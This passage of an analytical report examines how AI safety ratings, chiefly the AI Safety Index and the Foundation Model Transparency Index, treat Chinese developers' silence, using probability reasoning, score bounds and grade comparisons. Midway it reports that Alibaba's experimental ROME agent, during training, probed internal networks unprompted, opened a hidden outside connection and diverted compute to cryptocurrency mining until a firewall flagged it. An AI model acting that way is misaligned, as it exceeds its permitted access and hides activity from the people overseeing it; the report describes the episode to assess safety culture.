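More generally, if a share *b* of developers have a practice and a share *r* of those publish it, a silent developer has the practice with probability *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *b*). Silence multiplies the starting odds by 1 − *r*, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A rater therefore needs a rough idea of how often developers of that kind publish what they do before drawing conclusions from silence.

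Nobody has measured what share of the Chinese developers with a given safety practice publish it. The share is probably neither close to zero nor close to one, since Alibaba has published a report on its alignment work, while DeepSeek reportedly ran risk evaluations without publishing them. If half of Chinese developers have a practice and half of those publish it, a silent developer has a one in three chance of having it.

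The example also assumes that nobody makes false claims. Suppose that 90% of the developers with the practice publish, but 20% of those without it also claim to have it. Then about 82% of claims are true, and a silent developer has an 11% chance of having the practice. False claims therefore weaken published statements as evidence of the practice more than they weaken silence as evidence of its absence. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should make false claims rarer among the developers it covers.

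Raters can also go wrong by counting the same silence many times. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have all of ten practices or none of them, and developers with the practices publish 20% of them. If developers decide about each practice separately, silence on all ten multiplies the odds by 0.8 ten times, and the probability that the developer has the practices falls to about 10%. But if a developer makes one decision for the whole company, such as never publishing anything about safety, the odds are multiplied by 0.8 only once, and the probability falls only to 44%. DeepSeek's silence is broad enough that it looks like a company policy. A rater has more reason to be suspicious about a missing item when the developer has published the other nine.

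### Score bounds

A rater can also avoid guessing by reporting score bounds, the lowest and highest scores a developer could have. The lower bound counts every unseen indicator (an item the rater scores) as unmet, and the upper bound counts every one as met.

Take two invented developers and ten indicators:

| | Met | Unmet | Unseen | Unseen counted as unmet | Unseen left out | Score bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
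| Developer A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 60–70% |
| Developer B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% | 60% | 30–80% |

A ranks first by a wide margin if undisclosed indicators are counted as unmet, and by a narrow one if they are left out. The bounds don't determine which is ahead, because B could be at 80% while A is at 60%. They can still rank some developers, since one with nine indicators met would rank above B even if B met every indicator it hasn't disclosed.

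Even when the two developers' bounds overlap, one can be more likely to be ahead. If each unseen indicator has the same chance of being met, B's expected score exceeds A's only when that chance is above 75%, so ranking B first requires believing that B does most of what it doesn't disclose. At the 44% chance used in the earlier example, A's expected score is 64% and B's is 52%.

B's chance of being ahead also depends on whether its unseen practices tend to occur together. If each has an independent 44% chance of existing, B is ahead of A about 8% of the time. But if there is a 44% chance that B has all five and it otherwise has none, B is ahead 44% of the time.

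If an indicator is "has published a safety framework" and the developer has published none, the indicator is unmet rather than unseen. "Tests for biological risks before launch" is unseen when the developer says nothing about it. Raters who use both kinds of indicator should separate them before calculating bounds, or they will count failures that anyone can check as unknown.

When a rater scores developers with bounds, a developer that reveals nothing about its practices gets 0–100%, which can look better than a frank developer's 40–50%. Bounds are useful for showing how much the rater doesn't know, but they put little pressure on anyone to disclose.

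### Chinese developers and foreign raters

Whether DeepSeek's silence resembles an unlabelled box of apples depends on how well the conditions hold for a Chinese company with a foreign audience.

Some items are much riskier to disclose than others. A safety framework is easy and lawful to publish, while the details of a hacking test could cause legal and commercial trouble. Disclosing impressive results can also hurt a developer. Smith's notes describe a model in which an outside party can harm the company and is more likely to do so when the news about the company is good. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate results. A Chinese developer whose tests show strong hacking ability could face a similar problem because American officials might treat the result as a reason for new restrictions.

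Outsiders can check some Chinese disclosures unusually well. If DeepSeek published safety tests of an open-weight model, a foreign rater could download the model and repeat them. So the worry that readers abroad would not believe the results is a poor excuse for withholding them. It is a better excuse for withholding claims about internal authority. A company can name the executive who can stop a launch, but a reader abroad can't easily learn whether that executive would ever do it. Western companies have the same difficulty proving such claims.

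Silence is stronger evidence of weak safety when the rater knows that the developer has something to disclose. Raters know this about policies and procedures, but often not about test results, because the published Chinese rules, unlike California's, don't clearly require tests for severe risks. If a large Californian developer publishes no summary of its results, a rater knows that something is wrong.

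The most doubtful condition is that the developer cares about the audience. Standard disclosure models barely cover this condition. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, observe that researchers have neglected whom companies disclose to. A Chinese developer has to satisfy the internet regulator, which can suspend its service, while a foreign nonprofit can only give it a bad grade. If few of the developer's customers or investors read that grade, the developer has little reason to spend a lawyer's time improving it.

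Chinese developers do care about foreign audiences, as the export registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax show. If a developer advertises its benchmark scores in English but says nothing about safety, its silence is harder to excuse, because it evidently wants to impress foreign readers. But foreign customers may care more about price and performance than about safety grades, in which case the developer is giving them the information they want.

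The lack of a published safety framework is probably stronger evidence of weak safety at Z.ai than at other developers, because Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish one and cares enough about foreign raters to have answered the Index's survey. DeepSeek made no such promise, so its missing framework is weaker evidence about what it does internally, and its silence about dangerous-capability tests is even weaker evidence.

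If Chinese developers publish a smaller share of what they do, a rater who counts every unseen practice as unmet violates measurement invariance, the condition that an instrument gives equal scores to groups that are equal in what it measures. But counting every unseen practice as met would reward developers that have done nothing.

### Openness as part of safety culture

Defenders of the harsher scoring reasonably reply that public openness is itself part of a sound safety culture, so silence is a fault whatever the reason for it. Other developers can't learn from a failure they never hear about, and outside experts can't find mistakes in an unpublished test. People who bear the risk of a catastrophe also have a fair claim to know what a company is doing to prevent one.

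Soviet silence about Chernobyl's control rods misled people who were trying to make reactors safer elsewhere, which is a reason to disclose safety problems. But the Soviets withheld that information from experts, so the case doesn't show that developers must publish everything. A developer could provide much of the benefit of publishing by reporting every bad test result to a competent regulator and to its peers. Private reporting is clearly better for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. In China, though, very little information about severe risks may be shared even privately.

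The reply is therefore right that silence should count against a developer, but silence doesn't mean that the developer has no tests, no whistleblowing policy and nobody who can delay a launch. A rater can score openness as a separate indicator and still treat the unseen practices as unknown. Suppose the rater adds openness as an eleventh indicator, which A meets and B does not. A's bounds become 64–73% and B's 27–73%. B could still score higher, but only if all five of its unseen practices exist and A's one does not.

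## Expert grades built from public documents

Some indicators in the AI Safety Index reward openness itself, and others cover practices inside a company, which reviewers can credit only if someone has described them. A developer that publishes little loses marks on both kinds, and its overall grade doesn't show how many it lost on each.

### How the Index reaches a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered the evidence and seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. The staff chose nine developers, mainly from Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but they kept it for one more edition. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why they included Mistral.

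The staff collected public documents, benchmark results, press reports and survey answers until 3 June. They arranged this material on grading sheets, which set out what they had found about each company on each of 37 indicators. The indicators belong to six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers tests of the current flagship model for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current Harms covers the model's results on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarks, incidents and military use.
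- Safety Frameworks covers the quality of the published framework.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and the company's stance on regulation.

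Reviewers gave each company one letter grade in each of the domains closest to their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give bioweapons tests a lot of weight and bug bounties very little, and another could do the opposite.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, although Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety has four. Different scores can also get the same letter. In the Winter 2025 edition, which gave domain scores as numbers, DeepSeek got 0.55 for Safety Frameworks and 0.00 for Existential Safety, and both appeared as an F. The institute seems to round down to the nearest letter, so an F covers everything below 0.7.

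Individual grades are confidential. Outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, or whether some of them treated missing evidence more harshly than others.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also writes that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". An A in every domain would therefore not establish that a developer had a good safety culture.

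The choice of indicators is a subtler problem. The institute looked for practices on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out some important ones, such as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely disclose them. The list therefore leans towards what the most open companies talk about, which are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned.

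### The Chinese developers over three editions

The institute has graded Z.ai and DeepSeek in three successive editions and Alibaba in two. The table gives the overall scores.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
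| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Note on Chinese regulation | No | Yes | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute gave both Chinese developers failing grades in Summer 2025. It published a caveat with the grades, saying that it had scored companies on self-governance and information sharing, which it described as far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had regulations that reduced the need for self-governance. It did not adjust the grades to account for these differences.

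Reviewers first received a note on Chinese regulation in November 2025, when they graded the Winter 2025 edition. The note sorts China's rules by legal force, from national laws down to policy speeches, and each domain's grading sheet summarizes the relevant ones. The institute wanted reviewers to judge Chinese companies within the system they work in, without assuming that a responsible company makes voluntary pledges and publishes its documents. The note also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them.

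Z.ai's score then rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the five Western developers in both editions gained only 0.11 on average. The difference can't all be attributed to the note, because too much else changed in the same edition. If it could, the note would have added almost half a point to a Chinese developer's score, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The panel grew from six reviewers to eight with the addition of Yi Zeng, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. A new reviewer can move a score noticeably because a domain needed only three graders. If one of three grades a company a full letter higher than the others do, the domain score rises by a third of a point. The reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

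The institute also changed its indicators, dropping two robustness tests, one of which measured how easily automated attacks could make a model ignore its safeguards. This probably helped DeepSeek, since the first recommendation to the company in Summer 2025 was to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability".

The institute also moved an indicator on lobbying from Governance and Accountability to Information Sharing. This would tend to lower the governance grade and raise the information sharing grade of a company with no record of fighting safety laws. DeepSeek's grades changed in this way, falling from D+ to D in governance and rising from F to C- in information sharing, and Z.ai's did the same. Meta, which had lobbied hard against such laws, rose slightly in governance and fell slightly in information sharing.

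But one indicator out of ten can hardly explain DeepSeek's gain of more than a full point in Information Sharing. The reviewers' comments on that domain mention China's mandatory incident reports and DeepSeek and Alibaba's work on national safety standards. These comments are the clearest sign that the note affected the grades.

The evidence had also changed, because Z.ai had disclosed more about its risk assessment since the previous edition and reviewers were looking at a newer model.

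The note stayed in the Summer 2026 edition, and all three Chinese scores fell. DeepSeek's fell by 0.55, most of its earlier gain. Two reviewers had left and one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so this change is no easier to attribute than the earlier one. But a Chinese developer can still get a very low score with the note in place.

In Winter 2025 Z.ai scored 1.50 for Risk Assessment, ahead of Meta and xAI on 1.18, partly because it let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. In 2026 it got an F after reporting that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM-5 model before release. Neither Chinese custom nor the reviewers' ignorance can explain this part of Z.ai's fall, because the company itself reported the lack of outside testing.

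The institute could measure the note's effect by giving two groups of reviewers the same grading sheets and leaving the note out for one group. Without such a test, a reasonable guess is that the note helped Chinese developers somewhat in Winter 2025, mostly in Information Sharing.

### How far the indicators depend on disclosure

Graders need relatively little help from the developer on nine of the 37 indicators, which make up all of Current Harms. Outsiders can run benchmarks on a model, check whether they can download it, and look for watermarks in its output. Journalists and courts reveal incidents and military contracts, and users can read a chatbot's privacy terms.

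About 18 indicators directly grade whether a developer has published something or taken a public position. They include every indicator in the Information Sharing and Safety Frameworks domains and a few from other domains, such as whether the developer publishes a strategy for existential safety. A developer that has published nothing fails these indicators, whatever it does in private.

The other ten indicators cover what happens inside the company. Five are in Risk Assessment, including tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release. Others cover how the company monitors models it uses internally and how it treats staff who raise concerns. Some of these practices are publicly visible, since a company usually advertises a bug bounty, but for most of the ten, a developer that discloses nothing may still meet the indicator without graders being able to tell.

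If secrecy alone explained the Chinese developers' low grades, they should do much better in Current Harms than in Risk Assessment, and two of the three do.

| Summer 2026 domain | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Mistral | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | C | D- | F | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Risk Assessment | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | C- | D | F | D- | D- | F |
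| Existential Safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | C | D+ | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Information Sharing | B- | D+ | D | D- | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba score one step below OpenAI in Current Harms, and above Meta, xAI and Mistral. In Risk Assessment they are at the bottom of the scale, while OpenAI has a C+. Current Harms accounts for about a third of each Chinese company's total marks.

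The secrecy explanation fits DeepSeek less well. Reviewers could see its model at work in Current Harms, but they gave it a D- there, only slightly better than its grade in Risk Assessment. Its benchmark results were mostly weak.

### What the grades in Current Harms and Risk Assessment reflect

Two of the Chinese developers did well on the benchmarks in Current Harms. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max came first among the eight models with results on Stanford's HELM Safety suite, which combines five tests, including ones for resistance to jailbreaks and to social bias. It scored 0.98 out of 1. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first, with 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies would forbid.

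Reviewers also credited Alibaba for how it handled a failure. During training, its experimental ROME agent began probing internal networks without instructions, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before the research team noticed. The researchers then described the episode in their paper, and reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed it". Publishing an embarrassing failure is better evidence of safety culture than publishing a policy, though a single episode can't show how Alibaba treats failures in general.

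The comparison with Meta and xAI is weaker than it looks from the letter grades. The grading sheet had no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so Meta's D- must be based on other evidence. One reviewer cited a jury's finding against the company over children's safety, which led to $375 million in penalties. xAI's Grok matched Google's Gemini on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, but xAI failed because of what Grok had done in public, above all mass-producing sexualised images of real people, including children.

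Incidents of this kind are easier to find in some countries than in others. The Future of Life Institute lists lawsuits over users' deaths under OpenAI and Google, while its entry for Z.ai says a Chinese agency found that the company's chatbot collected more personal data than users had authorised. Z.ai's products may have done less harm, but American plaintiffs also file public complaints that English-speaking researchers can read. A Chinese developer loses marks in Risk Assessment if a test for bioweapons risk goes unreported, but it loses none in Current Harms for a death that nobody reports.

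The Risk Assessment sheet shows a wide gap in disclosure. OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 describes tests with virology questions, laboratory protocols and DNA design, and testing by several outside groups, including government institutes in Britain and the United States. The corresponding entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned".

Z.ai's case is more mixed. The sheet records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but contains no details of them. Z.ai's technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark when it assessed the hacking risk of Claude Opus 4.7. The institute counted the test as risk assessment for Anthropic but not for Z.ai. That seems fair, because Anthropic drew a conclusion about risk from its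 result and Z.ai presented its score as an achievement. Z.ai did measure a dangerous ability and publish the result, but there is no sign that a high score would have changed its plans.

The grading scale has no option for reviewers who don't know. An F in Risk Assessment means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", so a reviewer who gives one is making a claim about the company as well as its documents. A reviewer with an empty row can give an F, guess at a higher grade, or decline to grade. The comments on whistleblowing in the governance domain suggest that reviewers handled empty rows differently. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

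However, undisclosed tests alone would not raise DeepSeek's overall grade very far. Suppose the reported undisclosed evaluations were as good as OpenAI's, and DeepSeek deserved a C+ for Risk Assessment. Because that domain is a sixth of the total, DeepSeek's overall score would rise from 0.47 to between 0.74 and 0.92, a D-. To reach Meta's level, it would also need undisclosed strengths in several other domains, some of which are scored on what a company publishes, so undisclosed work could not count there.

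### The Western developers at the bottom

In Summer 2026, Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, and the three Chinese developers average 0.74. The gap between Chinese and Western developers in the Index therefore comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. An explanation based only on nationality would have to account for the gap between these two sets of Western companies, which is larger than the overall gap between Western and Chinese developers.

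Mistral failed five domains and got a D- in Information Sharing. It came last among the eight models on every set of benchmarks the institute used, so its poor disclosure coincides with poor test results. Reviewers added that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

Alibaba and Mistral disclosed similarly little about risk assessment, and both got an F for it. Yet on HELM Safety, Alibaba came first and Mistral last. A rater couldn't have predicted this from their silence alone. Benchmarks of ordinary refusals don't measure whether a company tests for bioweapons risks, so Alibaba could still deserve its F, but its silence doesn't seem to come from a general neglect of safety.

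xAI failed despite having published a safety framework. Reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team, and the framework names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. They gave it a D, only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba got without a framework. So the reviewers don't hand out high marks simply for publishing a document.

Z.ai's lead over xAI comes almost entirely from the Current Harms domain. Across the other five domains, both companies average about 0.7. A more lenient view of Grok's record would be enough to reverse their order.

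These comparisons can't show that the Index treats Chinese developers fairly, because a company that deserves a low score might also lose marks for practices that reviewers can't see. Information Sharing may contain an example of unfair treatment. Five of its ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation. They cover a G7 reporting scheme, the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and the institute's own survey and statement on superintelligence, but not the Chinese industry pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed. That pledge appears on the Safety Frameworks sheet for reference, and one reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic".

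### Whether compliance counts as culture

The reviewers have been inconsistent about how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. In Winter 2025, they praised Chinese developers for content labels and incident reporting, both of which Chinese law requires. The Future of Life Institute wrote that such rules gave these companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. It also praised Z.ai for being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. But in Summer 2026, it told all three Chinese companies to move beyond "passive deference to regulation".

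Reviewers used "complete passivity" to criticize a company's strategy for highly advanced AI, not its compliance with rules about watermarks.

Reliable compliance can reasonably be considered a form of safety culture. Culture shows mainly when safety conflicts with another aim, and rules often create such conflicts. A company that delays a popular product because it hasn't finished a required assessment has put safety first, even though the law required it to. Someone at the company had to notice the problem, report it, and persuade a manager to accept the delay.

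Legal duties also tend to last longer than promises, as the retreat from pledges to pause suggests. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what companies do. Its reviewers concluded that safety can no longer rest on self-governance and needs external verification. A rater who believes this should welcome oversight by a regulator that can suspend a company's product.

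Defenders of Chinese developers can also appeal to consistency, because law increasingly shapes Western safety frameworks too. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older voluntary policy. The compliance document covers cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy doesn't link to a capability threshold, and it defines large-scale harm using numbers that match California's law. If reviewers credit Anthropic for a document that a statute helped to produce, they can't refuse Alibaba credit for a watermark just because a statute required it.

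The best reply is that compliance is only as good as the rules, and the Chinese rules hardly cover severe risks. Perfect compliance would be evidence that a developer takes harmful content and data security seriously, which matters, but the Index mainly covers other dangers. The regulator also learns about a new model's abilities largely from the developer, so a developer that waits for the regulator to identify a new danger may be waiting for information that only the developer has.

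Compliance is also little evidence of motive. A company may follow a rule because its engineers believe in it or because its lawyers fear a suspension, and the filing number looks the same either way. Safety engineering ranks cultures on a ladder, with companies that dutifully follow procedures at the bureaucratic level in the middle. By that standard, good compliance should earn a developer a middling mark for culture, whether it is Chinese or Western.

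The reply is right about severe risks, where the panel had good reason to give no credit for deference alone. But it doesn't justify marking down a practice that a company carries out. A watermark helps people recognise a fake image just as well when the law requires it. The reason behind a practice shouldn't affect scores on indicators of practice, but a rater judging culture needs evidence of what a company does beyond its duties. Alibaba helped to write China's binding standard on watermarks, and DeepSeek contributed to standards for frontier risks. Those contributions are better evidence of culture than compliance alone, although a company may also join a standards committee to keep the rules convenient for itself.

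A rater also has to check that the company complies with the law. The watermarking indicator is supposed to measure real-world use. For Google, the Future of Life Institute described a working system and the tool that detects its watermarks. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, it entered a shared "Yes", cited the Chinese standard and said the government enforces it. The Institute therefore gave three companies credit for a law without looking at their products. The finding about Z.ai's data collection shows the risk, since Chinese rules already forbade providers to collect unnecessary personal information when the agency named Z.ai's chatbot. A reviewer could check the watermarks by spending an afternoon with each company's image generator.

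## Transparency checklists and companies' own answers

The AI Safety Index's reviewers had to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Other raters use checklists, which leave less room for judgement because a developer either has disclosed an item or hasn't. But a checklist score still depends on how much the rater finds, and a developer that fills in the checklist itself usually scores higher than one that leaves it to outside raters.

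### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team led from Stanford has run the best-established checklist since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they had made public. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use after release. The researchers scored one model per company, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Both of these companies have since released newer models.

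| Companies that wrote their own report | Score | Companies whose report the researchers compiled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
| Writer | 72 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Google | 41 | Mistral | 18 |
| Amazon | 39 | Midjourney | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | xAI | 14 |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| **Average** | **54.1** | **Average** | **25.0** |

The overall average is about 41. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta, and both Chinese companies finished well ahead of Mistral and xAI.

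The score counts disclosures, and Wan and colleagues don't present it as a measure of safety. A developer that publishes a risk evaluation gets the same point whether the results are good or bad. On several safety indicators, it can also get the point by stating that it has no bug bounty, that no outsider tested the model before release, or that it sets no risk thresholds. A company with no safety programme could therefore get a fair number of points by disclosing that it has none.

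### How much cooperation raises a score

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves, indicator by indicator, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. The seven that reported on themselves scored, on average, more than twice as high as these six. Among the six, Anthropic scored highest, followed by DeepSeek and then Alibaba.

The American companies other than IBM average 36.5, and the two Chinese companies average 29. But among companies that wrote no report, the Americans average about 25, slightly below the Chinese companies.

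Writing a report accounts for only part of the gap between the groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask how a supplier built its model. Without those three, the first group averages 36.5, and its lead shrinks from 29 points to 11.5. Companies that are already more open may also be more willing to write reports. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one on the whole index, which suggests that the first group is somewhat more open anyway but gained a lot from writing the reports.

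The 2024 edition provides better evidence that asking companies for information matters. In 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using only public documents, and the average score was 37. In 2024, they used the same 100 indicators but asked companies for reports, and the average rose to 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was easy to provide, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create training data. A rater using only public documents would have marked all of this new information as undisclosed.

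DeepSeek and Alibaba may have similar information they would disclose if they took part fully. But we can't simply add 16.6 points to their scores, because the 2025 indicators are stricter and new information doesn't always earn a point.

Chinese companies' refusals are only weak evidence that they are less cooperative than Western ones. Wan and colleagues name five Chinese companies that they contacted, and none wrote a report. Baidu and 01.AI declined, and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did not reply. But ten companies from other countries didn't write one either, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. Seven of the 22 companies named in the paper did write reports. If those seven had been chosen at random, there would have been about an 11% chance that none was Chinese. Refusals have also become more common overall, since 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report on themselves,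 down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

DeepSeek did take part later, when the researchers sent every company its draft scores. Like Anthropic, it commented on them. This stage raised scores by almost ten points on average across all companies.

The researchers' searches also missed information. For the six companies without their own reports, they ran an AI agent alongside the human search. The results differed most often for Alibaba, where the agent found more on 16 indicators and the humans found more on another 16. The final report combines both searches, and a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round for the two Chinese companies. But since each search missed so much, both probably missed some of the same information, so Alibaba's 26 may be a little low.

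### What DeepSeek and Alibaba publish

The table shows how many points seven developers got in six parts of the index.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information (of 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power (of 9) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Capabilities (of 4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risks (of 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
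| Safeguards in the model (of 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release (of 7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

DeepSeek and OpenAI have similar totals, 32 and 35, but publish very different things. They got the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators, which means 10 indicators earned a point for both. If each company's points were distributed at random, they would share about 11.

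DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it built R1. Stanford CRFM gave it points for releasing the weights, describing the architecture in enough detail for others to reproduce it, explaining the training stages, and naming the chips it used (2,048 Nvidia H800s for the underlying model). OpenAI got no points for its model's basic design or the computing power used to build it.

On risks, safeguards and monitoring, DeepSeek got 2 points out of 17 and OpenAI got 12. DeepSeek got one point for listing the risks it considers and one for explaining that it used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better answers, to make R1 less harmful. It got no points for evaluating risks, setting risk thresholds, showing that its safeguards work, or having a procedure for reporting incidents. The indicator on risk evaluation requires results at the time of release, so results published later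 wouldn't have counted. DeepSeek's total means it got at most one of the three points on accountability, which cover oversight before release, protection for whistleblowers, and commitments to governments.

DeepSeek's public page on how its models work lists made-up answers, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content and discrimination as risks. It doesn't list biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. The listed risks are close to what Chinese regulators ask about, so the company may have written the page with their categories in mind.

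Alibaba's disclosures are much like DeepSeek's. The two companies got the same result on 88 indicators, and Alibaba earned a point that DeepSeek didn't on only three, two of which covered safeguards for outside developers and for business customers. The Qwen 3 paper gives a total of 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 119 languages, and Alibaba got a point for the size of its training data, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives it a zero for how it acquired the data. Alibaba got no points for risks, safeguards in the model, or monitoring.

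Small differences in these scores mean little. DeepSeek got a point for its product roadmap because it had told users to look forward to "multimodal support". It got none for the computing power used in training, because it published chip-hours and left readers to work out the number of operations.

Some indicators may also fit Chinese companies badly. Wan and colleagues concede that their team, based entirely in the United States, may have defined some of them in a Western way, and they suggest that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government through other channels. DeepSeek scored zero on the indicator for disclosing any evaluation with government bodies after release, although it can't offer a public chatbot in China without answering to a regulator. It might have earned the point by naming the regulator and saying what they evaluate together.

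### Whether the silence on safety is a choice

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish long technical papers in English, so their silence on safety looks deliberate. The argument is strong for DeepSeek, whose paper on R1 reports results on more than a dozen tests of ability. The company clearly had the staff and the English to add a page of safety results, and foreign readers to publish it for.

The points that DeepSeek could have had for a plain "no" are even harder to explain away. It got zero on at least seven such indicators:

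- outside testing before release
- contracts with risk evaluators
- protection against model theft
- risk thresholds
- a bug bounty
- a process for reporting flaws
- legal protection for researchers who look for them

Chinese secrecy law is very unlikely to stop a company from saying that it has no bug bounty. DeepSeek commented on its draft scores, so someone there had presumably seen the checklist.

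A company can still have several reasons for deliberately staying silent. By saying nothing, DeepSeek avoided the public embarrassment of writing that it sets no risk thresholds, though that answer would have gained it a point from Stanford. It also avoided the requests for details that would have followed if it had said it does set them.

American developers also disclose selectively. OpenAI discloses as little about the design of its model as DeepSeek does about risks. Each company seems to publish what helps it. DeepSeek gives its models away and wants engineers to use them, while OpenAI sells access to closed models and needs customers and governments to trust it. But OpenAI necessarily has a model design it could describe, whereas DeepSeek may have no results to disclose, because a company can release a model without testing it for severe risks.

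Meta is the closest Western comparison. It released the weights of Llama 4, wrote its own report, and faced neither Chinese law nor a language barrier, but it got only 3 of the 17 points for risks, safeguards and monitoring. So a Western developer can also be open about its model but disclose little about safety. IBM also released its model's weights and got nearly every point, which shows that open-weight developers can disclose more.

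Language therefore does little to excuse DeepSeek and Alibaba, though their papers don't show whether they tested for severe risks without publishing the results.

### Z.ai's answers to the AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps by asking companies directly. Its Summer 2026 survey had 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on models that companies use internally, and 9 on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba and DeepSeek (China), xAI (United States) and Mistral (France) did not.

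The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places in the Index. Answering may raise a company's score, or companies with more to show may be more willing to answer. Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba is a rough test of the first explanation, because both work under the same laws and only Z.ai answered. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. The Index counts taking part in the survey as one of ten indicators in one domain. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, taking part would add only about 0.07 points to the overall score.

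Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a point for this kind of statement, but the AI Safety Index counted it against the company. Z.ai and Alibaba both got an F for Risk Assessment there, although Alibaba had admitted nothing. Neither index is wrong, since they measure different things, but a company doesn't obviously benefit from answering the survey honestly.

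A rater should still value Z.ai's answer, because companies have little reason to invent admissions that make them look bad. Such an admission is easier to believe than a claim to have a strong safety team.

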